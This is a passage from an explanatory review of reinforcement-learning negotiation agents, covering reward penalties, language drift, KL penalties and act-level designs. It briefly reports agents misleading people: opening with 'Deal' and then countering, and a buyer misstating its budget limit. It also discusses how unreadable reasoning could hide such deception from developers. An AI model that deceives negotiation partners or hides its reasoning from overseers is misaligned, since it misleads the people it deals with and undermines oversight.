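| −0.3 | 50% | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
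| −1 | 68% | +1.33 | +0.60 | −0.97 |

With any penalty, the moderate deal gets a positive push, and the pushes on the $10 opening no longer cancel out. They add up to −0.30 with the smaller penalty and −0.60 with the larger, so the agent becomes less likely to open that low.

If the training partner never refuses, the penalty for failing to reach a deal has no effect on training, because the agent never receives it. The four attempts might then earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the update would be the same whether the penalty were zero or a thousand points.

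A partner that refuses very rarely is almost as bad. If it accepts the firm demand 95% of the time, the penalty for a failed negotiation must exceed 11 points to make the moderate offer the better choice. A penalty that large would give the agent an incentive to accept terrible terms from a partner that did refuse, so changing the partner is safer.

Two earlier sellers fit this reasoning. The price-rewarded seller in He et al. trained with a single simulated buyer, and it rarely sold to most of its test buyers despite a penalty for no deal. A similar penalty worked better for the seller in Verma et al., which learned from recordings that contained real refusals.

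Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used a milder penalty of 0.3 for failing to reach a deal. They trained sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as the price, trim and service plan of a car. The seller's reward for a deal runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, minus small deductions for formatting errors and long conversations. The penalty makes even the worst contract better than none. That suits a business for which every possible contract is worth having, but not a seller whose costs make some contracts unprofitable.

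The penalty did not stop these sellers from opening high. After training at a higher learning rate, the two largest models usually proposed specific terms in their first message, which the untrained versions rarely did. Those terms would have earned the sellers about 0.75 if accepted immediately, and the final deals earned about 0.13 less. The sellers had learned to ask for a lot and then concede, which avoids the penalty as long as they concede in time to reach a deal.

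The starting model mattered even when the reward was the same. With the same learning rate, training improved the score by only 0.001 for the smallest model, which has 2.3 billion parameters, and by 0.078 for the largest, which has 31 billion. Training gave the smallest model better terms but fewer deals, the reverse of what reinforcement learning did in the bilateral trade study. However, the size comparison used only one training run per model, and the two smallest models also had a different design from the others.

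Tabacof and Joglekar raised the smallest model's learning rate to ten times the shared value, and its average score rose by 0.050. Most of the gain came from one of the two test buyers, a later GPT model from the same family as the training buyers. The other was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Because each family had only one test buyer, it is unclear whether family made the difference. The seller's language also degenerated, with fragments of its formal commands appearing in the text of 92% of its messages. The score could still rise because it depends only on the value of the deals and the cost of no deal, not on the wording.

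### A seller with several buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues started again from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it as a seller facing three buyers at once. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. Each buyer had a different private budget and could not see the other conversations. All three were frozen copies of the April study's buyer, which had learned to bargain hard and could walk away.

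The reward is the seller's profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, with a maximum of 1. No deal earns 0, and offering to sell below cost or breaking the other rules earns −1. This is close to the April reward, but the seller learned in a different order:

- **Steps 0 to 12:** The seller stopped offering prices below its cost, a mistake that had ended about a quarter of its negotiations.
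- **Steps 12 to 30:** Its agreement rate rose from 46% to 62%, but at prices barely above cost.
- **Steps 30 to 72:** Its share of the possible profit climbed to about 68%. It also learned to find the buyer with the largest budget, who eventually accounted for 97% of its deals.

This seller learned to close deals before it raised its prices, the reverse of the April buyer, which became greedy first. The most likely reason is the training partner. The April buyer faced an untrained seller that made concessions, so low offers worked immediately. The July seller faced trained buyers who opened at 25% to 30% of the list price, so it first had to find any profitable deal. The change of role and the number of buyers may also have contributed.

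A seller with several buyers also risks less by holding out, because one refusal does not end the negotiation. In one conversation, the seller asked each of three buyers for the full list price of $34.99 for a stroller caddy that had cost it $18.75. One buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The untrained model had sold the same product for $19 to the first buyer it approached.

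In the main test, the trained seller closed 83% of its negotiations and earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for the best untrained model, GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues then ran a harder test of whether the strategy would carry over, with five buyers, nine messages, more varied budgets and no control over the buyers' opening offers. The buyers came from three stages of the April training run, so they were still closely related to the seller's training partner.

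The trained seller's agreement rate fell to 71%, although all 12 untrained models closed more deals than in the main test, and two of them closed more than 95%. The new conditions had evidently made deals easier to reach, but the trained seller held out for more and lost some of them. Liu and colleagues call this strategic selectivity. The average reward supports that interpretation, since the trained seller earned 0.54 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.40.

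That ranking depends on counting an unsold product as zero. If each failure cost the seller more than about 0.57 on the same scale, GPT-5.1 would have scored higher than the trained seller, because it failed in 5% of negotiations and the trained seller in 29%. A shop with perishable stock or expensive storage might well face such a cost. It would need to include that cost in the reward and train with buyers who leave about as often as its real customers do.

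## Keeping the language readable

Changing the reward for a deal or the penalty for no deal affects how hard an agent bargains, but it doesn't reward the agent for writing normal English. In Deal or No Deal, the reward depends only on the final division. If an agent types "ball ball ball" and its partner then gives up the balls, policy gradient training makes "ball ball ball" more likely, just as it would a polite request that got the same result.

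### How words lose their meaning

Training with a frozen partner limits degenerate language to some extent. The partner learned from human dialogues how to respond to words like "hat" and "ball", and it keeps responding to them in the same way throughout training, so the agent usually does best by using the words in their ordinary senses. When the partner also learns, its responses can change to fit whatever the agent writes.

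Suppose two agents negotiate in perfect English, and then both swap the words "hat" and "ball" in everything they read and write. Every negotiation ends in the same division and earns the same reward, so the reward does not favor English over the swapped version. The agents compete over the objects, but both get zero if they enter different divisions, so they benefit from understanding each other but not from writing messages that a person could understand.

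In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this kind of drift with a translation game. One network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The first network's reward increased with the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption, and the second kept learning too. The reward was not based on the English itself, but the researchers could compare the English with a human translation.

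BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. During joint training, the German BLEU score rose from 16.3 to 24.5 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one run, the first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child", and the second network learned to translate "punk" as the German for "child". No training text used "punk" in that sense, so the networks must have acquired it during joint training.

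In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift drops grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Semantic drift changes what words mean, as with "punk". In functional drift, an agent's actions stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one deal and then carries out another. A person bargaining with an agent could easily miss functional drift, because each message may look normal.

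### The Bob and Alice transcript

The best-known example of language drift comes from Facebook's early experiments. In June 2017, The Atlantic published a conversation between two agents, Bob and Alice, which Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reproduces. Bob writes lines such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice sends nearly the same message six times, "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated up to eight times.

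Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that the agents had started out in English, but some early experiments rewarded them only for achieving their goal. As a result, after thousands of conversations with each other, they were using words in ways that people would not. Lewis and colleagues report the same divergence from human language when they updated both agents, so the transcript almost certainly comes from runs in which both sides were learning. It does not come from the agent they later tested with people.

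It is less clear whether the garbled words meant anything. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interprets one of Bob's lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" and calls the shorthand efficient. Dhruv Batra, another of the Facebook researchers, suggested in 2017 that repeating a word five times could mean wanting five of an item. A Facebook spokesperson said conversations like this sometimes ended in a deal, so the agents could sometimes coordinate.

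But Alice's messages hardly change, and 20 words is a lot for a message about balls, so some of the repetition may be padding. Lee and colleagues' first network also repeated words, because nothing in its reward encouraged it to end a message. The linguist Mark Liberman compared the conversation to Google Translate's output for nonsensical input in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. Cao and colleagues' test of whether messages reveal an agent's values would be a good way to find out whether the repetition is padding.

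According to a timeline by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Facebook announced the research on June 14, and the technology site Co.Design published part of the conversation on July 14. Between July 30 and August 1, several news organizations reported that Facebook had shut the system down. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) told other journalists to calm down.

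Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on July 31. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers did stop the runs that produced garbled language and changed the training, because they wanted agents that could talk to people. The paper and Facebook's post had described both the problem and the solution in June, so the change was at least six weeks old when the alarming reports appeared.

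### Freezing the partner and mixing in imitation

Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and mixed in regular imitation updates to keep the language readable. They then measured the agent's perplexity on human messages from the test set to see how far it had still moved from human usage. A perplexity of 5 means that the next word is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among five equally likely words. The imitation agent scored 5.47 and the rewarded agent scored 5.86, so the typical probability assigned to the word a person had used fell from about 18% to 17%.

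The rise in perplexity may not mean worse English, as Lewis and colleagues cautioned. If the agent has learned to refuse an offer that people usually accept, it gives "deal" a lower probability, which raises its perplexity even if its refusal is grammatical. The researchers also used each model to rank 2,083 human messages as possible next turns. The message the person had sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitation agent and 518th for the rewarded agent, a very slight improvement. Both measures test how well a model predicts human messages, so they cannot establish that the agent's own messages are readable.

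Freezing the partner does not always keep the language readable. The word-by-word agent built by He and colleagues also trained with a fixed partner, and its language still collapsed. A network trained on human messages replies to any input, even garbled input, and if the reply happens to favor the agent, training reinforces the garbled message.

Lu and colleagues varied the weight given to imitation updates in the translation game to measure how much these updates reduced the gain in German. With a weight of 0.1, the German score improved by 11.8 points, but the English deteriorated. A weight of 1 stopped the deterioration and left the German gain almost unchanged, at about 11.7 points. A weight of 5 also stopped it but reduced the gain by about a quarter, to about 9.0 points. In a negotiation, imitation updates can also make the agent compromise too much, as they did in Kwon and colleagues'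 tests.

Seeded iterated learning, Lu and colleagues' own method, needs human text only at the start. It begins with a model that has learned from human text, called the student, and repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher for reward for a short time while its partner also learns.
2. Use the teacher to write a new set of messages.
3. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, then start the next cycle from the improved student.

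A student model that imitates its teacher only briefly learns regular patterns more readily than odd, one-off usages. In most cycles, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

| Training in the translation game | Change in German score | Change in English score |
|---|---|---|
| First network frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both networks learning for reward | +11.3 | −10.2 |
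| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

Freezing the network that writes the English preserves its language perfectly but gives up more than half of the possible gain. The 2017 work instead froze the agent's partner, so the agent could still change its own wording. Seeded iterated learning kept both the English and the gain. But when Lu and colleagues stopped the cycles partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply, so the method has to run for as long as the agent trains for reward. In a simpler game, a short training phase taught the teacher too little, and a long one let its language drift before the student copied it.

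The translation game rewards both networks for the same outcome, so these results may not carry over fully to bargaining. If the teacher learned to make extreme demands, the student would presumably learn to make them too, though in cleaner English.

### The KL penalty

Developers of large language models often use a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, as in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). The agent then trains on

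adjusted reward = r − β · KL

KL = Σ p(message) · log [p(message) / q(message)]

Here r is the agent's points, p and q are the probabilities that the agent and the reference model assign to each possible message, and β sets the size of the penalty. The sum runs over all possible messages. In practice, software estimates this sum from the words the agent writes, by adding up log p − log q for each word.

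In an invented example, the reference model has three possible replies to an offer. One trained agent now bargains harder, and another has kept the same strategy but its language has become garbled. The penalty uses β = 0.5.

| Reply | Reference model | Hard bargainer | Garbled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deal" | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| "i need the hat" | 49% | 89% | 1% |
| "hat hat hat" | 1% | 1% | 49% |
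| KL | 0 | 0.37 | 1.87 |
| Penalty in points | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The garbled agent receives a penalty five times as large as the hard bargainer's, because it often sends a message that the reference model almost never sends. The hard bargainer has cut its acceptance rate from 50% to 10%, and its penalty is only 0.19 points. If refusing more offers earns it one extra point, its net gain is still about 0.8 points.

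The penalty also does little to prevent repetition when the repeated sentence is ordinary. An agent that always answered "i need the hat" would lose 0.36 points per answer. These deductions add up over a conversation, so a larger β would discourage repeated refusals. However, it would also keep the agent close to the reference model's other habits, such as an imitation model's readiness to accept offers.

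One advantage of the KL penalty over mixed imitation updates is that it applies to the agent's own conversations, including ones unlike anything in the human dialogues. However, the developer has to run a second model, the reference model, throughout training, and its probabilities may be unreliable in unfamiliar conversations.

### Checking the meaning as well as the English

Lee and colleagues tried a similar reward term in the translation game. They added the log probability of the English message under a separate language model, which raised the final English score from 12.4 to 21.6. But the term measured only whether a message looked like English. In their example, a network could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion, and the term would not penalize it.

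The researchers therefore added a third term, using a model trained to match captions with images to score how well the English message matched the picture that the caption described. With both language terms, the English score reached 23.7, and the researchers no longer found substitutions like "punk" for "child". The German score also rose, from 24.5 with no language terms to 27.9 with both, so in this game, keeping the language human helped the networks do the task.

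A bargaining agent's messages often come with a formal offer. If an agent writes that it can pay $35 but formally offers $30, software can detect the mismatch and penalize it. This check would catch functional drift that a grammar test would miss. Liu and colleagues and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* both use formats that would make it easy to implement.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) restricts the agent more tightly. A language model with fixed parameters generates several candidate sentences, and reinforcement learning trains only how the agent chooses among them. This method reduced drift and worked best with human partners, but it cannot help when none of the candidates is suitable.

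### Drift in large language models

Reinforcement learning can still damage the wording of language models, even though they have learned from far more English than the 2017 networks. This happened in Piche and colleagues' failed runs in 2025 and with Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller in 2026. But Liu and colleagues' trained buyer still wrote plain English in its published conversation, and so did the greedy agents that Piche and colleagues trained.

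Many current agents also write out private reasoning before each message. Liu and colleagues' frozen seller helps keep the buyer's dialogue readable, but it doesn't receive the buyer's reasoning, which can therefore take any form that leads to a good offer. A model can also gradually stop reasoning before it acts, a problem called "thinking collapse". *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains language models on a negotiation game, compares its method with an earlier one designed to prevent this.

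In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied reasoning models rewarded only for a correct final answer. They proved that this reward sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning text can drift from human language, whereas supervised training on fixed data does. In their experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training when the starting model could not already produce the behavior the task required. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different ways of writing.

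This may explain the mixed record in negotiation. A general language model can already make a low offer or refuse a high price, so training can often succeed by making those moves more frequent, without any new kind of language.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the maximum reward, but this result is weaker evidence about readability than it appears, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but gets the answer wrong only once in 10,000 attempts. The model's drift score is about 0.6, and it would grow without limit as the errors approached zero, even though every sentence stayed readable. Sullivan and Koller reply that the meaning of the reasoning has changed if it now leads to different answers. That is reasonable for problems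 that people cannot solve, but a buyer can learn to pay less without changing what its words mean.

Experiments provide evidence that requiring readable reasoning can lower a model's performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing the mixing made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. In a 2025 study by Jose, removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made their results considerably worse, so the models were evidently using text that people could not follow. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, however, keeping the language readable improved performance, perhaps because their language and image models supplied useful information that the networks had not learned. The effect probably depends on the task and on how a developer enforces readability.

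Unreadable reasoning would make a negotiation agent's deception harder to detect. When Liu and colleagues' buyer misstated its limit, for example, a developer could tell from readable reasoning whether it was bluffing or had misunderstood its budget.

### Clear English and extreme demands

Keeping the language readable does little to moderate an agent's demands. The Atlantic reported that after Facebook's researchers adjusted their model, some agents stayed understandable but developed bad negotiating strategies. Liu and colleagues' buyer agent made its very low opening offer for the cologne in clear English.

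Readable messages can also mislead. One of the 2017 agents, which combined reward training with planning, often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated the people it was negotiating with. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent's model predicted these phrases would help get its offer accepted, because in the human dialogues they usually came at the end and the other person rarely kept negotiating.

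## Choosing the move separately from the wording

With imitation updates and KL penalties, one network still produces both the move and the wording, so every reward update can change both. He et al. built an agent in which reward training doesn't change the wording. One part turns the other side's message into a dialogue act, another picks a dialogue act in reply, and a third finds a human-written sentence to express it. In tests with people, this design protected the language, but the agent still bargained about as hard as before.

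### From message to move and back

Suppose the agent is the seller in the conversation about the used television. The buyer says $275 is a little high for a ten-year-old set, asks for a lower price, and ends with "How about 150?"

The parser, a set of hand-written rules, looks for prices first. A number with a dollar sign is a price. The buyer's "150" has no dollar sign, so it counts as a price only if the words around it also appeared next to prices in the training dialogues and it is at most 1.5 times the listing price. The parser then goes through an ordered list of patterns and takes the first that fits. A message containing the first price in a conversation is a proposal, so the parser outputs propose(price=150). A message with a new price later would be a counter, and one repeating the previous offer would be an "insist".

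The manager is a recurrent network that reads the scenario and the dialogue acts so far, then predicts the next act. It chooses from fewer than ten kinds of move. It represents prices on a scale where 1 is the agent's target and 0 is its bottom line. A seller's target is the listing price, and He and colleagues set the seller's bottom line at 70% of that, or $192.50 for the television. The buyer's $150 becomes about −0.52. The human seller in the recording countered with $245, or about 0.64. Because the scale is relative, the manager can apply what it learns from televisions to cars.

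The generator then turns counter(price=245) into a sentence. It searches a store of human messages in which a blank replaces the price, as in "How about [price]?" It keeps the messages that answered a proposal with a counter and ranks them by how closely the proposal each one answered resembles the buyer's message, giving rare words more weight. It picks at random from the best matches, favoring sentences that a simple language model rates as probable, and fills in the price.

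The generator uses the buyer's full message because the dialogue act alone contains too little information. If the buyer asks about scratches, the manager's reply may be just "inform", and the generator has to find a sentence about the item's condition.

The sentences it finds are grammatical but do not always fit the conversation. In one test, an agent buying a fitness tracker answered "Hi!" with "yes, i really need one, what color is it?"

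Reinforcement learning changes only the manager and leaves the parser's rules and the stored sentences as they were. A good deal can make the manager more likely to choose counter(price=245). The agent can still repeat a demand, but it cannot learn to write "ball ball ball" unless that phrase is in the stored sentences, which people wrote.

### What the dialogue acts leave out

The human seller offered free delivery with the $245 price, and the buyer asked for delivery at $225. The parser reduces these messages to counter(245) and counter(225), so a manager could not trade delivery against price and would treat $225 with delivery and $225 without it as the same offer.

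The parser also discards tone. Any message containing "no" or "not" can count as "disagree", whether the person is politely declining or about to leave in anger, so the manager gets little warning that a partner is losing patience. The rules can also misclassify a message. "No problem, deal" would count as a disagreement because the rule for agreement excludes messages that contain a disagreement word.

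But reducing messages to moves can also make an imitation agent less likely to agree too readily. In the earlier example where "deal" had a 30% chance and seven other openings had 10% each, a manager that predicts moves would give "counter" a 70% chance if all seven openings begin counter-offers.

This may help explain a difference that He and colleagues found before any reward training. When the seller of the $60 tracker asked for the full price with delivery, the word-level imitation agent replied, "yes, i can do that." The act-level imitation agent opened at $36 and bought it for $49.

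### Three rewards

He et al. trained the manager with three different rewards and, for comparison, a word-level agent with the same three. Each agent trained for 5,000 conversations against a fixed imitation model.

- **Utility:** the agent's own gain. In Deal or No Deal this is the value of its objects. On the Craigslist task it falls from 1 at the agent's target price to −1 at the other side's.
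- **Fairness:** the gap between the two sides' utilities, where a smaller gap is better.
- **Length:** the number of messages in the conversation.

A failed negotiation earned −1 under every reward function. A buyer rewarded for utility therefore earned the same for leaving as for paying the full listing price.

If training used the same scale as the published results, that −1 would also have given the fairness agent a higher score for no deal than for a deal with a gap of more than 1 between the two sides' utilities. On the Craigslist task, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the gap is twice the size of either side's utility. The television deal, at $225, has a gap of about 0.4, but a price below about $213 or above about $254 would give a gap of more than 1.

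### How the agents did with people

Workers on Mechanical Turk each chatted with one of the agents or with another worker, without choosing which. Afterwards they rated their partner's human-likeness from 1 to 5. These are the results on the Craigslist task:

| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility | Agreement rate | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Word-level, imitation | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 7.8 |
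| Act-level, imitation | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Act-level, hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Word-level, utility reward | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Act-level, utility reward | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
| Word-level, fairness reward | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Act-level, fairness reward | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 |
| Word-level, length reward | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | 13.8 |
| Act-level, length reward | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 |

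The word-level agent trained with the utility reward almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. Its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote, compared with 100% for the word-level agents trained with the other two rewards.

The act-level agent trained with the utility reward did not lapse into degenerate language, and people rated it 2.8 for human-likeness, compared with 1.7 for the word-level agent. But it insisted on its price, and 78% of its negotiations failed, compared with 69% for the word-level agent. That difference would need roughly 180 conversations per agent to be statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that separating the moves from the wording made the bargaining tougher, though the separation clearly did not make it softer.

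The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how much stubbornness alone lowered them. The act-level agent drew on the same stored sentences before and after training, so its rating must have fallen from 3.3 to 2.8 because of its choice of moves. The word-level agent's rating fell from 3.0 to 1.7. If stubbornness also accounted for about half a point of that drop, the damage to its language accounted for the other 0.8 points.

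Deal or No Deal gave similar results:

| Agent | Human-likeness | Score (agent vs. person) | Agreement rate | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.6 | 5.5 vs. 5.3 | 78% | 5.8 |
| Word-level, imitation | 3.8 | 4.7 vs. 5.0 | 70% | 5.0 |
| Act-level, imitation | 3.2 | 5.2 vs. 5.0 | 67% | 7.0 |
| Act-level, hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 vs. 5.2 | 72% | 8.0 |
| Word-level, utility reward | 1.7 | 2.9 vs. 1.8 | 33% | 10.4 |
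| Act-level, utility reward | 2.8 | 3.3 vs. 2.3 | 38% | 9.5 |
| Word-level, fairness reward | 3.2 | 5.7 vs. 5.9 | 79% | 4.0 |
| Act-level, fairness reward | 3.5 | 4.2 vs. 5.4 | 77% | 7.6 |
| Word-level, length reward | 1.6 | 3.4 vs. 2.9 | 48% | 9.2 |
| Act-level, length reward | 2.5 | 2.5 vs. 3.1 | 54% | 11.0 |

Here too, the two agents with the utility reward reached similarly few deals, and people rated the act-level agent as more human. The word-level agent with the fairness reward avoided the usual collapse. Most of its offers were reasonable, and people accepted them at once, so the conversations were short and natural.

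The length reward produced hard bargaining on the Craigslist task, even though the reward doesn't depend on price. The agent that asked for $36 three times and then lost the tracker was trained with this reward. Agreeing on a price ends the conversation, so refusing one was a way to keep it going. The agent also learned to prolong conversations more harmlessly, by asking questions. When it played the buyer, 42.4% of its messages were questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models.

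He and colleagues conclude that the act-level agents optimized their rewards while staying reasonably human-like. The claim that they stayed human-like is well supported, but it is doubtful that they optimized their rewards when the partner was a person. With human partners, the agent trained for fairness had a larger gap between the two sides' average scores than the imitation agent did on both tasks. In Deal or No Deal, the gap grew from 0.2 to 1.2 points. The length reward produced longer conversations in Deal or No Deal but shortened them on the Craigslist task, from an average of 14.0 messages to 11.8. The agents may well have earned more of each reward against the imitation model they practised with.

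### What a utility of 1.00 means

The perfect utility of 1.00 for an agent that closed 22% of its negotiations makes sense only as an average over completed deals. It means that the agent got its target price whenever the other side agreed. If failures had counted as zero, the completed deals would have needed an average utility of about 4.5, which would require a buyer to get the $275 television for about $45. If failures had counted as −1, the seller would have had to pay the buyer about $100.

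The scores published in Deal or No Deal seem to count failed negotiations as zero. Otherwise, the act-level agent with the utility reward would have averaged only 3.3 points in the deals it reached after holding out. If failures count as zero, that 3.3 average implies about 8.7 points per completed deal, which is what one would expect from a hard bargainer.

To compare the Craigslist agents fairly, the failures have to go back in. With the −1 from training, the act-level utility agent's average reward is

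0.22 × 1.00 + 0.78 × (−1) = −0.56

and the rule-based agent's is

0.75 × 0.23 + 0.25 × (−1) ≈ −0.08

The same calculation for the other agents, with no deal worth either 0 or −1, gives:

| Agent | Average if no deal is worth 0 | Average if no deal is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Act-level, imitation | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Act-level, hand-written rules | 0.17 | −0.08 |
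| Word-level, utility reward | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| Act-level, utility reward | 0.22 | −0.56 |

The act-level agent became much worse at bargaining with people, as judged by its score on the measure it was trained on, which fell from −0.11 to −0.56. It would have had to close about 46% of its negotiations at its target price to match the rule-based agent.

If a failed negotiation counts as zero, however, both agents with the utility reward score higher than the rule-based one. The act-level utility agent loses this lead once the penalty for a failed negotiation exceeds about 0.09. A seller with plenty of other buyers might reasonably set a lower penalty.

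### Splitting the difference

He and colleagues blame the stubbornness on the imitation model that the agent practised with, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence.

To fix this, the rule-based agent uses a hand-written rule to set the price instead of leaving it to the learned model. A simple model predicts the kind of move to make next from the previous two moves. When the agent makes a counter-offer, it splits the difference between the two sides' current proposals. It rejects a formal offer worse than its bottom line and accepts any other.

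If this agent were selling the television, it would answer the buyer's $150 with $212.50, halfway between that offer and its listing price. If the buyer then moved up to $180, it would ask for $196.25.

In Deal or No Deal, the agent keeps an estimate of what each object is worth to the other side. After a disagreement, it gives up the object worth least to it relative to that estimate and takes one it estimates is worth nothing to the other side. This lets it look for good trades as well as compromises.

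The rules worked well with people. On the Craigslist task, the agent closed 75% of its negotiations with an average utility of 0.23, and it had the highest human-likeness rating of any agent on both tasks. In Deal or No Deal, the agent and its human partners each averaged 5.2 points.

The rule-based agent's success shows that a developer can correct a bad strategy directly when the moves are in a readable code. A word-level agent has no separate price to which a rule could apply. The result offers little guidance on improving reinforcement learning, because the rule-based agent was not trained with rewards.

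A fixed rule can also be easy to exploit. If the television buyer keeps repeating $150, the seller's counter-offers go from $212.50 to $181.25 and then to about $166, halving the gap between the two sides each time. Unless another rule stops it, the seller goes below its bottom line of $192.50 with the second of these offers. When the agent is buying, its bottom line is the listing price, so it would accept a formal offer at full price. The people in the test did not know the rules, but regular customers could work them out.

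Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, tried a stricter rule in the same three-part design. Their agent accepted only deals that met 70% of its target, and it closed only 0.9% of its negotiations with a mix of scripted opponents. The opponents were variations on the same agent, so some may have been equally strict. Even so, the result suggests that agents following hand-written rules can also bargain too hard.

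### How fair was the comparison?

For the word-level agent in the Deal or No Deal tests, He and colleagues used Lewis and colleagues' 2017 code but left out planning and the regular imitation updates during reward training. They did this to make the comparison fair, since the act-level agent had neither. But the imitation updates were meant to protect the language, so the experiment shows how much choosing moves separately helps compared with a word-level agent that lacks this protection. The advantage over the full 2017 method is probably smaller, because few of the people who tested the 2017 agent seemed to notice it was a machine.

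The lack of imitation updates may also have affected the bargaining. The 2017 agent, which had them, reached a deal with people in 67.3% of negotiations, compared with 33% for the word-level agent here. This is weak evidence because the two tests used different workers, but it is consistent with Kwon and colleagues' finding that mixing in imitation makes an agent compromise more. Testing an act-level agent with regular imitation updates would have been useful.

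The paper also contradicts itself about the agents without reward training. The text says the word-level imitation agent "better matched human statistics such as dialogue length and utility", but the caption of the results table says the act-level agents matched better on all measures. The numbers support neither statement. On both tasks, the act-level agent was closer to people in utility and the word-level agent was closer in length. In agreement rate, the act-level agent was closer on the Craigslist task and the word-level agent was closer in Deal or No Deal. The sentences after the quoted one criticize the word-level agent for short conversations and low utility, so the agents' names may have been swapped in the quoted sentence. The confusion does not affect the comparison of the reward-trained agents.

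### The same result with other agents

Later work supports the finding that agents can bargain hard even when their language is not degenerate. Kwon and colleagues trained agents to score points against a fixed partner. The agents exchanged only dialogue acts, yet they still learned to "badger their partner with the same unfair proposals".

Yang and colleagues trained a manager by reinforcement learning while keeping the parser and generator fixed. They scored the utility of a deal from 0 at the opponent's target price to 1 at the agent's own, and scored no deal as 0. Against a cooperative opponent, both the agreement rate and the average utility were 0.57. The manager therefore got its full target price in the deals it closed, but failed to reach a deal in the other 43% of negotiations, even though the opponent gradually conceded.

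Adding a separate network that predicted the opponent's type improved the manager's results. The network chose among seven types, and after six of the opponent's turns it was right more than 69% of the time, compared with about 14% by chance. The manager then favored moves that should lead to good replies from that type. Agreement with the cooperative opponent rose to 88%, and average utility rose to 0.78. With a competitive opponent, agreement barely changed, from 42% to 44%. The training used labels for the opponents' types, which a developer would not normally have for real customers.

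*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the stored sentences with a large language model. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, chooses one of 11 bargaining strategies. Software turns this choice into a plain English instruction, and ChatGPT writes the message. RoBERTa is trained first on human dialogues and then with reinforcement learning, while ChatGPT stays fixed. Another copy of ChatGPT plays the seller, and a third judges whether the two have reached a deal.

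On the Craigslist task, reward training raised the buyer's average benefit from 0.23 to 0.34. The benefit is 0 at the seller's target price and 1 at the buyer's, and no deal counts as 0. The agreement rate fell from 66.5% to 61.2%. Dividing the average benefit by the agreement rate gives the benefit per deal, which rose from about 0.34 to 0.55. Deng and colleagues call the loss of deals inevitable for a buyer trying to maximize its own benefit. The loss of about five percentage points is small compared with He and colleagues' result, but the sellers were all language models, and a person might have refused more often.

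The chosen strategy also did not include a price, so ChatGPT still set the amount of each offer. When Deng and colleagues had Vicuna or Llama 2 write the messages instead, the buyer got better prices but fewer deals. They infer that ChatGPT compromises more readily. In this design, the model that writes the messages also affects how hard the agent bargains. A developer who wants the manager to control the bargaining has to let it set the price as well as choose the kind of move.

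*FishBargain* (2025) uses a similar division of labor to help sellers on an online flea market. Its planner chooses a move, such as a counter-offer or a rejection, before a language model writes the message. The software picks the persuasive technique at random, such as stressing the item's quality or the seller's lowest price, which varies the wording without changing the move.

Liu and colleagues present their 2026 seller as an advance on such modular designs because reinforcement learning trains its bargaining and its language together. Protecting the language is a weaker reason for separating the two than it was in 2018, because a general language model is less likely to end up repeating a few sentences than He and colleagues' word-level network was. Being able to inspect and limit the moves is still useful, and Liu and colleagues' April buyer kept this ability by stating each offer as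 a formal move.

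## Learned plans and price calculators in place of hand-written moves

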